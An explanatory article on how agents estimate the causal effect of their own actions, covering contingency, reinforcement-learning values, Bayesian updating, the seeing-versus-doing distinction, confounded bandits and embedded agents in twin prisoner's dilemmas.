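# How agents learn the effect of their own actions on the quantities they optimise

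## What must an agent learn about its own actions?

In psychology, economics and machine learning, an agent is anything that chooses among actions in pursuit of an objective. Examples include a rat with a lever in its cage and a program that picks which advertisement to show on a web page. The objective is the quantity the agent tries to maximise, such as food pellets, clicks or points in a game. An agent rarely knows in advance how its actions affect that quantity, so it has to act, watch what happens, and work out how much of that it caused.

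In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described the difficulty of dividing the credit for a successful strategy among the many decisions that went into it, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, argue that the division has to be causal, so an action should get credit in proportion to the difference it made to the total reward. Psychologists study the same problem in animals and people by varying how much rewards depend on what the subject does.

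### A button that sometimes pays

Suppose an agent can press a button or wait at each moment. A reward arrives with probability 0.7 if it presses and 0.5 if it waits. The agent knows neither probability at the start.

To use the button well, the agent must learn three things: how often a reward follows a press (seven times in ten), how much that reward is worth to the objective (say one unit, minus any loss from pressing), and how often a reward would have come anyway (five times in ten). Each can change without the others. If the reward is food and the agent has just eaten, the food loses its value, although the button works as before. If someone starts handing out more free food, only the rate of rewards without a press changes.

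Psychologists measure the dependence of an outcome on an action by its contingency:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

For the button, ΔP = 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. *Context and Time in Causal Learning* explains that ΔP ranges from +1, when the outcome always occurs with the action and never without it, to −1, when the action reliably prevents the outcome. At zero, the action makes no difference. ΔP gives the effect of pressing only if nothing else causes both the presses and the rewards, which is why intervening to set an action differs from observing it.

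An agent might record only its presses and the rewards that follow them. After 100 presses and about 70 rewards, it concludes that pressing is worth 0.7. Waiting through the same 100 moments would have brought about 50 rewards, so pressing added only about 20, and the agent has overstated its effect by a factor of 3.5. This error can lead it to choose the worse action. If each press takes effort worth 0.3 rewards, the agent calculates a net gain of 0.4 per press and keeps pressing, although waiting would bring 0.5. More presses would make the 0.7 estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

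*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a tally of how often responses are rewarded would show no change. A response brought a reward with probability 0.6 in both phases. The probability of a reward without a response rose from 0 to 0.9, so ΔP, the difference between the two probabilities, fell from 0.6 to −0.3, and responding now lost volunteers money. In the first experiment, volunteers tested on the third day cut their responding by more than half, though individuals varied widely.

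ΔP is an average over many presses. It leaves open how many of the rewarded presses actually needed the press. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this quantity the probability of necessity: given that the action and the outcome both occurred, the probability that the outcome would have failed to occur without the action. The button's two numbers do not settle it. Here are two ways in which 100 moments could be made up, and both produce exactly the button's behaviour:

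| What the moment would bring | Pressing never prevents a reward | Pressing often prevents a reward |
|---|---|---|
| A reward either way | 50 | 20 |
| A reward only if the agent presses | 20 | 50 |
| A reward only if the agent waits | 0 | 30 |
| No reward either way | 30 | 0 |
| Rewards if the agent always presses | 70 | 70 |
| Rewards if the agent always waits | 50 | 50 |

In the left-hand column, 20 of the 70 rewarded presses, or 2/7, would have gone unrewarded without the press. In the right-hand column it is 50 of 70, or 5/7. These are the lowest and highest values that Tian and Pearl's formulas allow for the button. No amount of pressing and waiting will narrow the range, because the agent can never press and wait in the same moment. If we assume that pressing never prevents a reward, the answer is 2/7. The same assumption fixes a related measure, which the psychologist Patricia Cheng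 calls causal power. This is the share of otherwise unrewarded moments in which a press would produce a reward, here 0.2/0.5, or 40 per cent. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) keeps these definitions and shows how partial knowledge of what causes what can tighten the bounds.

The ambiguity is harmless for an agent trying to maximise its long-run reward, since pressing adds 0.2 each time in either column. But it matters to a court deciding whether a particular exposure caused a particular illness.

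### States, rewards and values

Most real problems run over many steps, and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, has the standard vocabulary for them. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the definitions in roughly this form. At each step the agent is in a state s, which in the simplest case contains everything about the situation that matters for what comes next. It takes an action a, receives a number r, the reward, and finds itself in a new state. Its policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward, with later ones counting for less:

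G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away is worth 0.86 now. This approach relies on the reward hypothesis, which holds that one can express any goal as maximising the expected sum of such rewards. Murphy remarks that whether this is true depends on what one means by a goal.

The two main quantities are both expected returns. The state value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the return it can expect from s if it takes action a first and follows its policy afterwards. V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) over the available actions, weighted by the probability that the policy chooses each one.

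For the button, if each moment is independent of the others and pressing carries no penalty, Q(press) = 0.7 and Q(wait) = 0.5, and the difference between them is ΔP. The two measures differ when actions affect later rewards. If every press emptied the dispenser for the next minute, ΔP for the present moment would still be 0.2, but Q(press) could fall well below Q(wait), because Q accounts for the rewards the agent would miss.

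When an agent has only two actions, a press can be compared with not pressing, but with twenty actions the right comparison is no longer obvious. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (2021) compares each action with the policy's average. The difference, Q(s,a) − V(s), is the action's advantage. Unlike ΔP, it depends on how often the agent takes each action. If an agent presses half the time, V = 0.6 and a press has an advantage of 0.1. If it always presses, V = 0.7 and a press has an advantage of zero, although the button has not changed.

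*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) uses this quantity to split a return into an average, a part due to the agent and a part due to chance. In its example, two people each pick their favourite lottery numbers and one of them wins a million. The winner's choice led to the prize, but both choices had the same expected reward, so the choice gets no credit and the win counts entirely as luck. For the agent that presses half the time, a rewarded press gives 1 = 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.3, where the terms are the average, the effect of pressing and luck. An unrewarded press gives 0 = 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.7. The effect of pressing is the same in both cases, and luck averages to zero over many presses.

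Learning algorithms do not always make this separation. Li and colleagues built a small test with a branch where a coin toss determines the reward, regardless of the agent's last action. That action deserves no credit, but of the methods they compared, only the advantage and their own method gave it none.

A learner can also allow for free rewards without computing ΔP. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (Cesarano, 2026), a theoretical paper, describes a learner that keeps a running expectation of reward for the whole situation and learns from the surprise, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. Free rewards raise the expectation. If it settles at 0.5 for the button, a rewarded press gives a surprise of +0.5 and an unrewarded one gives −0.5, so the average over presses is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2. In general, the average update is proportional to ΔP times the outcome's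 current value to the learner, so a fully sated learner learns nothing from even a perfect contingency. This result holds only if the free rewards are of the same kind as the earned ones and no separate signal announces them.

Agents also differ in how they store what they have learned. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes model-based from model-free agents. A model-based agent stores its predictions of what follows each action separately from what each result is worth. A model-free agent need only store the final Q values, which are quick to look up. But if a reward loses its worth, the model-free agent has to relearn every Q value that depended on that reward, while the model-based agent only has to correct one entry.

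### Beliefs and bits

None of these quantities comes labelled. The agent has to estimate them from outcomes that are partly random, and Bayes' rule prescribes how far each outcome should move its opinion. In words: the probability of a hypothesis after seeing some evidence equals its probability beforehand, multiplied by how probable the hypothesis made the evidence, and divided by how probable the evidence was overall. In symbols:

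P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior and P(H | E) is the posterior. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, not the probability of the hypothesis. Statisticians call it the likelihood, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* describes as unfortunate.

An agent needs many trials to detect a small effect, even if it makes the best possible use of each one. Suppose the agent already knows that waiting is rewarded half the time, and gives equal odds to two hypotheses. Either the button works and a press is rewarded with probability 0.7, or the button is dead and a press is rewarded with probability 0.5, the same as waiting. One rewarded press raises the probability that the button works from 0.5 to 0.35/0.60, or about 0.58, while one unrewarded press lowers it from 0.5 to about 0.38. Seven rewards in ten presses raise it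 only to 0.69, and the agent needs roughly a hundred presses, with seventy rewards, to be almost certain that the button works.

Information theory supplies a measure of how unsure the agent is. The entropy of an uncertain outcome is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

with the sum running over the possible results. The lecture slides *Information&Entropy* show where the logarithm comes from: it is the only continuous measure that is never negative and that adds up when events are independent. The base 2 sets the unit, the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47, since one can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has none.

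Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the entropy of another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

An agent could choose heads or tails with equal probability and place the coin on the table with that side up. Someone who does not know the choice has 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin, and someone who knows it has none, so the choice and the coin share 1 bit of information. If the agent instead calls heads or tails and then tosses a fair coin, the call does not help predict the result, so the call and the coin share 0 bits. The coin is equally unpredictable to an outsider in both cases, but the agent controls it only in the first.

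The result for the button is close to the result for the toss. If the agent presses half the time, its choice and the reward share about 0.03 bits of information. They would share the same amount if the button's effect were reversed, with a reward probability of 0.5 for pressing and 0.7 for waiting. Mutual information measures how much an action affects the reward, but not whether it makes the reward more or less likely.

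### What to maximise, and when to experiment

Researchers have built four main kinds of learner from these parts, and they differ in what the agent tries to make large.

- Bayesian updating maximises nothing by itself, but combined with a rule for decisions it yields an agent that picks the action with the greatest expected gain, given its current probabilities.
- Reinforcement learning maximises the expected return, and adjusts values or a policy step by step as rewards arrive.
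- An agent that seeks empowerment maximises the mutual information between its actions and the states that follow, which amounts to maximising its control.
- A curious agent maximises what it learns, or some stand-in for learning such as the novelty of a state or the size of its own prediction errors.

Empowerment and curiosity are intrinsic rewards, which the agent generates for itself. Murphy recommends such rewards when the task's own reward is rare or missing. Both differ from the objective. An agent rewarded only for control has no preference between the button and a button with the reverse effect. One rewarded only for gaining information has no reason to keep pressing once it knows both probabilities, however good the food.

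An agent that does care about the food must instead choose between exploitation, taking the action that looks best on present evidence, and exploration, trying another action that may turn out worse but will improve later choices. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an online shop that must decide whether to keep showing customers its most profitable suggestion or to test others. The simplest formal version is the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward the agent forgoes by not choosing the best machine every time.

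Pure exploitation can fail badly even on the button. Suppose the agent tries each option once and then always chooses the one with the higher average reward so far. With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, its first press goes unrewarded and its first wait is rewarded. Its estimate for pressing is then 0 and its estimate for waiting stays above 0, so it never presses again. Over the next thousand moments, it gets about 200 fewer rewards than it would by always pressing.

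An agent with the opposite habit, pressing every time because presses are often rewarded, gathers no evidence about the 0.5 probability of reward without a press. To learn what its presses do, it must sometimes wait, and while ΔP is positive it loses 0.2 rewards on average each time it does. A common remedy is to act at random some fixed fraction of the time, say one moment in ten. In the button example this prevents the lock-in, but an agent that has already learned that pressing is better still waits one moment in twenty, losing about ten rewards in every thousand moments. Lowering the fraction as evidence builds up reduces this loss. A Bayesian agent can also use its posterior, which represents its remaining uncertainty about each action, to calculate the value of one more trial.

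## Why is an agent's own choice not ordinary evidence?

After each trial, an agent knows what it did and what happened next, and it can update on both using Bayes' rule. But if it updates on its own action as it would on somebody else's, it can become confident of something for which it has no evidence.

### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference between observing an action and performing one. P(y | x) is the probability of y on the occasions when X happens to take the value x. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone sets X to x from outside. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain it with Pearl's example of a lawn sprinkler. The season affects both the rain and the use of the sprinkler, and both of these make the pavement slippery. The probability of any combination is a product with one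 factor per variable, given its direct causes:

P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(slippery | sprinkler, rain)

If someone turns the sprinkler on by hand, the season no longer affects whether it runs. The second factor disappears and the others stay the same.

Suppose half of all days fall in the dry season, and a sprinkler has no effect on the rain. In the dry season, the sprinkler runs on 80 per cent of days and it rains on 10 per cent. In the wet season, the sprinkler runs on 20 per cent of days and it rains on 60 per cent. A passer-by who sees the sprinkler running can infer that it is probably the dry season, and should put the chance of rain at 0.2. A gardener who turns it on without checking the calendar learns nothing about the season from doing so, and should put the chance of rain at 0.35.

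An agent cannot work out from probabilities alone which factor to delete. Kaddour and colleagues point out that a diagram with its arrows reversed, in which slippery pavement comes before rain, can fit the observations equally well. An agent has to know or assume what causes what to work out the result of an intervention from observations.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a hierarchy whose first three levels are seeing, doing and imagining. A driver who asks whether braking hard will avoid an accident is asking a question about doing. Asking afterwards whether the braking prevented the accident is a question on the third level, which also includes the probability of necessity.

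### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game to show how an agent can deceive itself. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows the number of the prize box, θ, always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records leave out θ.

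The model predicts perfectly when the expert is choosing. If the expert reaches for box 1, the model predicts a prize there. When the model chooses for itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks each box half the time, matching the expert's overall frequencies. It then updates on its own choice just as it would on the expert's, and assigns probability 1 to the prize being in the box it picked, whichever box that is.

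The algebra shows where the error enters. Write a for the choice and o for what the box turns out to hold. Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | a, o) = P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) P(a | θ′) P(o | θ′, a)

with the sum running over both possible locations θ′. The factor P(a | θ) describes how the expert's choice depends on the location of the prize. When the agent chooses without knowing θ, the probability of its choice is some number Q(a) that is the same for both locations. Put Q(a) in place of P(a | θ) and it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

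P(θ | do(a), o) = P(θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) P(o | θ′, a)

Suppose the expert is right only 90 per cent of the time, and the agent has picked box 1 but not yet opened it. There is no outcome yet, so both formulas omit the last factor. Conditioning on the choice gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. Intervening leaves the probability at 0.5, which is correct.

Once the agent opens the box, the prize or frog reveals θ whichever formula the agent uses. The error from conditioning on its own choice lasts longer when outcomes are noisy. Ortega and colleagues built a bandit with five arms, one of which pays 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If an imitator conditions on its own choices, each pull multiplies the odds that the pulled arm is the best, against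 any one rival, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A missing reward divides those odds by only 0.75/0.25 = 3, so every unrewarded pull doubles them. Starting from 0.20, one unrewarded pull raises the imitator's probability that the arm is the best to 0.33, whereas the do formula would lower it to about 0.08.

In one sample run, the conditioning agent pulled a bad arm 19 times out of 20 and collected five rewards. It also settled on a bad arm in another of its three runs. The intervening agent tried several arms in all three of its runs and ended mostly on the best one. Six runs are only an illustration, but the sixfold and threefold factors show why the result is not due to chance.

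Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn nothing about its task from its own actions, only from their effects. This conclusion depends on the order of events. If a host hid the prize in whichever box the agent named, the choice would determine θ, and do(a) would also give certainty. Standard reinforcement learning avoids the delusion because it treats an action as a label that selects which distribution of outcomes applies, without assigning the action a probability. Ortega and colleagues see a parallel in the brain, where the motor system sends a copy of each command to the sensory system so that the body's own movements are not mistaken for outside events. Some researchers think this is why people cannot tickle themselves.

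### Models that read their own output

A language model can make this error because it starts as a predictor of human writing, and each word it generates is added to its input alongside the user's words. The people who wrote its training text often knew things that the text does not state. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Its input then includes the statement that Maxwell is the author. In human writing such a statement is usually good evidence, so the model defends its guess.

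When a model treats its own choices as evidence, Ortega and colleagues expect little harm if the observations already reveal most of what the writer knew, but large errors if the observations are ambiguous and the model can't gather more.

One proposed training method, counterfactual teaching, has the agent predict what the expert will do and then act on its own prediction. The expert then shows what it would have done at that point, and the training penalises the agent more the less probability it gave to that action. The expert must be present throughout, because old demonstrations don't show what follows when the agent departs from the recorded choice.

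Douglas and colleagues show that an agent does not need the expert if it trains repeatedly on the results of its own actions. They also describe a second error that this training corrects, in which a model misjudges its own future behaviour. In their example, a player chooses a heart or a diamond in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes later, and every other sequence loses. Players who choose at random win with a heart opening in 1/4 of games and with three diamonds in 1/8, so two thirds of the winners open with a heart. A model that learns from these players and then imitates the winners also opens with a heart two thirds of the time. Yet it would win every time if it opened with a diamond, because the winners it imitates always follow an opening diamond with two more.

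If the model now trains on its own games and again imitates the winners, the odds of a diamond opening double each round, so the share of diamond openings rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining approaches the best policy in the limit, and small models trained on simple games behaved as the theory predicts. They argue that fine-tuning chat assistants on their own answers has a similar effect, but they did not test this on language models.

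### When something hidden drives the choice

In the prize game, the expert had information that the model lacked. The same problem can arise without an expert if an unrecorded factor influences both the agent's choice and the outcome. Statisticians call such a factor a confounder. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) gives a hypothetical example in which rich patients always take a treatment and are healthier anyway, while poor patients take it only on prescription. Records of who took the treatment and who recovered would then make the treatment look better than it is.

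In 2015 Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, described a casino that exploits a confounder. It has two slot machines. Sober gamblers and drunk ones are drawn to different machines, depending on which lights are blinking, and the gamblers do not know this about themselves. The machines detect who is drunk and adjust the odds. Each of the four situations is equally common:

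| Gambler | Lights | Machine the gambler wants | Chance of winning there | Chance of winning on the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Not blinking | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Drunk | Not blinking | 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Drunk | Blinking | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Gamblers who choose their own machine win 15 per cent of the time on either one. A state inspector who assigns people to machines at random finds that both pay out 30 per cent of the time, the legal minimum, so the casino passes. In symbols, P(win | machine) = 0.15 and P(win | do(machine)) = 0.30.

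Randomising removes one source of bias in the data. A coin toss does not depend on whether people are drunk or the machines' lights are blinking, so the people assigned to machine 1 are, on average, like those assigned to machine 2. Bareinboim and colleagues note that the statistician R. A. Fisher advocated random assignment for this reason. For example, doctors who prescribe an expensive drug mainly to well-nourished patients will overrate it, and a randomised trial removes that bias.

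But random assignment measures an average over all gamblers, and in the casino that average leaves out information a gambler can use. Gamblers assigned at random win 30 per cent of the time on either machine. The contingency of winning on the choice of machine is therefore zero, and a learner that compares only these averages has no reason to prefer either machine. Yet a gambler who always plays the machine they do not want wins 45 per cent of the time. This works because drink and lights produce the impulse to play a particular machine, so the impulse carries information about the hidden state.

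Bareinboim and colleagues therefore have the agent ask how each machine would pay given the machine it is inclined to play, and choose

the a that maximises E[Y_a | X = x]

where x is the inclination, a the final choice and Y_a the reward that a would bring. To estimate these values, the agent stops just before acting, notes its inclination, and only then varies its choice. Records of gamblers who followed their impulses already supply half of the values, which leaves only the results of resisting an impulse to discover.

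They tested the idea with Thompson sampling, a bandit method that draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. Over 1,000 plays, the ordinary version won about 150 fewer times than the best possible strategy, which matches the gap of 0.15 per play between 0.45 and 0.30. A version that treated the inclination as one more observation fell short by about 11 wins, and the full method, which also used the records, by about 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) confirms that the ordinary version's regret grows linearly, so it does not improve with more plays.

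In a second casino, machine 1 looked better among gamblers who followed their impulses (0.40 against 0.15), but machine 2 looked slightly better under random assignment (0.375 against 0.35). The best policy was again to resist the impulse, whichever machine the impulse was for.

The method assumes that someone is free to overrule the agent's inclination. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* objects that in medicine it is often impossible or unethical to overrule a patient or a doctor, and proposes using records of who followed the advice. The agent must also be able to detect what it was about to do, which might be easier for a gambler than for a program whose first output is its action.

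### An agent inside the world it predicts

An impulse can be evidence because it has causes. Considered decisions have causes too, and Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that an agent should sometimes learn from its own decisions as well. Their agent is part of the world it predicts, and other parts of that world may resemble it. Two copies of one AI model, or two animals with shared genes, tend to act alike in similar situations, so one's action is evidence about the other's.

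The agent holds beliefs about whole universes. Each universe λ specifies both how the agent behaves and how its surroundings respond. When the agent takes action a after a history h, it reweights each universe by how probable that action was there:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

Here ρ is the average prediction over all the universes. The term λ(a | h) has the same role as P(a | θ), the factor that Ortega and colleagues delete.

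The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma against a twin. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. Suppose the agent gives probability α to the other player being an exact copy that will make the same choice, and otherwise expects it to cooperate with probability q, regardless of what the agent does. Conditioning on its own choice, the agent expects 2α + (1 − α)2q from cooperating and α + (1 − α)(1 + 2q) from defecting. The difference is 2α − 1, so it cooperates if α is above one half. If the agent instead treats its choice as an intervention, it learns nothing about the other player from that choice, and defecting is better by 1 whatever α is. Philosophers call the first way of choosing evidential decision theory and the second causal decision theory. When the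 other player is certain to be a copy, the contingency between the agent's cooperation and its twin's is 1 under evidential decision theory and 0 under causal decision theory.

Meulemans and colleagues study agents that condition on their own actions. They prove that such an agent's predictions converge on the truth if its prior gives some weight to the true universe, including the agent itself. They also prove that in repeated games such agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent plays its best response to its own beliefs and nothing that happens noticeably contradicts those beliefs.

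In one example, two identical agents do not know they are identical and care only about the current round. If they begin by defecting, each matching move strengthens their belief that they are playing a copy. After k rounds they switch to cooperation if α, here their prior probability that the other player is a copy, exceeds m/(1 + m), where m is the prior probability that an unrelated player would have defected k times in a row. With m = 0.2, they switch if α is above 1/6. If m never falls low enough for α to exceed the threshold, they defect forever.

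The convergence result is weaker support for cooperation than it may appear, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium and the prior determines which one the agents reach. Once both always cooperate, neither sees what would happen if it defected. They keep cooperating because each believes that the other would respond to defection by defecting too, and this belief can persist without being tested.

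Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that counting actions as evidence can also make predictions worse. They study joint AIXI, which predicts its actions and observations as a single sequence. It is a variant of AIXI, an idealised and uncomputable agent that considers every environment a program could generate and favours simpler ones. In the simplest environment they consider, each observation repeats the preceding action. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never learns this rule, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of true observations shrinks to zero. The ordinary AIXI predictor, which does not treat actions as evidence, keeps that probability above a fixed level.

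The predictor assigns some probability to programs that stop producing output. Redistributing that probability among the possible next symbols partly repairs the fault, because the predictor then learns any deterministic environment that keeps running, whatever the actions. Whether it also learns stochastic environments is an open question. The negative theorem does not prove that joint AIXI would act badly, because it relies on uncomputable action sequences chosen by an adversary, and joint AIXI might never produce one.

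Joint AIXI also falls outside the set of processes it considers possible, so it has no accurate model of its own choices to converge on. Meulemans and colleagues construct a class of universes that includes agents using that same class, as their theorems require. The construction is an ideal that no physical computer could run in full.

### When the two treatments agree

Conditioning on an action and intervening give the same posterior when P(a | θ) is equal for every θ that the agent still considers possible, because that factor then cancels in Bayes' rule. This happens if the agent chooses by tossing a coin and knows that it does. It also happens if the agent can see θ before it acts, because only one value is then possible. When the observations nearly reveal θ, the two posteriors are close. Similarly, Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents behave exactly the same whether or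 not they condition on their actions, if the prior treats the agent's policy and its environment as independent.

The same condition shows that the model's mistake in the prize game was to use the expert's P(a | θ) for choices it had made blindly. With an accurate model of itself, it would have assigned probability one half to choosing each box, wherever the prize was, and conditioning on its choice would have done no harm. Training on its own actions gives it such a model, which is why the remedy of Douglas and colleagues works without an explicit do-operator.

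This correction does not resolve the twin's dilemma, because even with an accurate self-model, the agent's choice is informative about the other player. Conditioning on the choice better predicts what the twin will do. Intervening measures what the choice causes, and the choice does not cause the twin to cooperate. Researchers still disagree about which of the two should govern the decision. Meulemans and colleagues favour conditioning, partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because today's foundation models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions. Ortega and colleagues regard that same feature as the source of the models' delusions.

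To find out what pressing a button does, an agent should update only on the rewards that follow, not on its own decision to press, because the button does not run a copy of the agent's program.

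## How does Bayesian updating estimate what an action does?

Once an agent has decided to update only on what follows its actions, it still has to turn a run of rewards and disappointments into an estimate. The first example of updating gave the agent just two hypotheses about the button, but the true probability of a reward could be anything from 0 to 1. A convenient way to represent an opinion about it is the Beta distribution, a curve over the possible probabilities p. The height of Beta(u, v) at p is proportional to

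p^(u−1) × (1 − p)^(v−1)

Here u counts rewarded trials and v counts unrewarded ones, and both include a few imaginary trials that stand for the prior.

### One press at a time

Suppose the agent starts with Beta(1, 1), a flat curve on which every probability is equally plausible. Its prediction for the first press is the mean of the curve, u/(u + v), or 0.5. If a reward arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the height of the curve at each p by p, the probability of a reward under that hypothesis. This adds one to u, so the posterior is Beta(2, 1) and the prediction for the next press is 2/3. An unrewarded press instead multiplies the curve by 1 − p and adds one to v.

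The same update can take the form of a correction:

new estimate = old estimate + (outcome − old estimate) / (u + v + 1)

If a reward counts as 1 and no reward as 0, the first press moves the estimate a third of the way to the outcome, and the ninth moves it an eleventh of the way. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a well-known psychological model of learning, each outcome also closes a fraction of the gap between the estimate and the outcome, and this fraction is called the learning rate. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) shows that Bayesian estimates follow this rule with a changing learning rate in a symmetric two-armed bandit, a task in which people look for the more profitable of two actions.

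The agent keeps separate counts for pressing and waiting. Suppose it gets six rewards in eight presses and four in eight waits:

| | Rewards | Trials | Posterior | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 6 | 8 | Beta(7, 3) | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Wait | 4 | 8 | Beta(5, 5) | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Effect of pressing | | | | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The estimated effect is the difference between the two means. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, 0.019 + 0.023 = 0.042, so its standard deviation is about 0.20.

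After these 16 trials, the probability that pressing is better than waiting is 0.83, so an agent with only one moment left should press if pressing carries no penalty. But the trials do not establish that the button works, since effects from about −0.2 to +0.6 remain plausible. If the averages stayed the same, the agent would need about 43 trials of each option to halve the standard deviation of its estimate.

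The figure of 0.83 also depends on a prior that rules out a dead button, because two separate flat curves assign zero probability to the two probabilities being exactly equal. An agent could instead start with even odds that pressing and waiting share a single unknown probability. After the same 16 trials, it would put the probability of a dead button at 0.54, slightly above the initial 0.5. The increase occurs because two separate probabilities can produce a wider range of results than one, which makes any particular unremarkable result less likely.

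Both calculations assume that the probabilities stay constant and that nothing hidden influences both the agent's choices and the rewards. In the casino with the blinking lights, an agent that followed its impulses would get a precise posterior for how often each action is rewarded when the agent is inclined to take it, rather than for the effect of the action itself.

### From counts to values

Pressing may have more than two possible results. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to this case, with one count for each result, and the predicted probability of a result is its count divided by the total. In a problem with many states, the agent keeps a set of counts for each combination of state and action. Vlassis, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe in their book chapter *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* how the agent adds one to the count for a transition when action a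 takes it from state s to state s′. A result that has never occurred keeps its prior count, so its predicted probability stays above zero.

Suppose a press might also break the dispenser for good, after paying out as usual, and that waiting never does. The dispenser survived all eight presses. With a prior count of one for each result, the agent has nine for survival and one for breakage, so it predicts survival with probability 0.9. Write θ for the true probability of survival and r for the average reward per press. If the agent presses at every step, then

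Q = r + γθQ, so Q = r / (1 − γθ)

With r = 0.7 and γ = 0.9, the average θ of 0.9 gives a Q of 3.7. The middle 90 per cent of the posterior for θ runs from 0.72 to 0.99, and over that range Q runs from 2.0 to 6.7. The average of Q over the whole posterior is 4.3, which is higher than 3.7 because Q rises more steeply as θ approaches 1. Uncertainty about r would widen the range of Q further.

If the reward rate for waiting is 0.5, always waiting is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Pressing therefore looks worse on average, but it has about a one in three chance of being better. An agent that stored only the two averages could not tell this situation from one in which it was certain.

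A fully Bayesian agent treats its own beliefs as part of the state. Vlassis and colleagues give the equation for its value, where b is the current belief and b′ is the belief after it adds the latest transition to its counts:

V(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) ]

Because b′ appears on the right, the agent accounts for what it would learn from each action (see the next section). The computation needed for an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent plans ahead. Bayesian Q-learning needs less computation because it stores a distribution over the return from each action in each state and uses no model of transitions. It treats these distributions as independent, although the value of one state depends on the values of the states that follow it.

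### What a prior is worth

The raw reward rates for the button were 0.75 and 0.50, a difference of 0.25. The prior reduced this difference to 0.20 by adding two imaginary trials to each option, one with a reward and one without. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count this as an advantage because it stops a few early results from shifting the estimate too far. Prior knowledge can also reduce the number of trials an agent needs and help it avoid a catastrophic action without first trying it.

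An agent can save more trials by assuming that the effects of its actions are related. In the online shop, a customer who has put one product of a brand in the cart probably likes that brand's other products too, so a single purchase is evidence about many suggestions. If an agent knows that a second button is identical to the first, it can start from Beta(7, 3), as if it had pressed the new button eight times.

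An agent with a misplaced prior needs more trials to reach an accurate estimate. If it starts with Beta(50, 50) and then gets 70 rewards in 100 presses, it estimates 0.60, halfway between its prior and the evidence. If the reward rate stays the same, its estimate will eventually get close to 0.7. But if a prior gives the truth a probability of zero, no amount of evidence can correct it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and the product is always zero.

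### The right update on the wrong model

Statisticians call a model misspecified if none of its hypotheses is true. A Bayesian with such a model typically comes to believe whichever hypothesis fits the data best. The usual measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)), where P(y) is the true probability of outcome y and Q(y) is its probability under the hypothesis. A smaller divergence means a better fit.

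When an agent's own actions generate its data, the beliefs that best fit the data depend on those actions. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) define a resting point for this process, called a Berk–Nash equilibrium, where the agent's actions are the best ones given its beliefs and its beliefs are the best fit to the results of those actions. They prove that if behaviour settles down, it does so at such an equilibrium.

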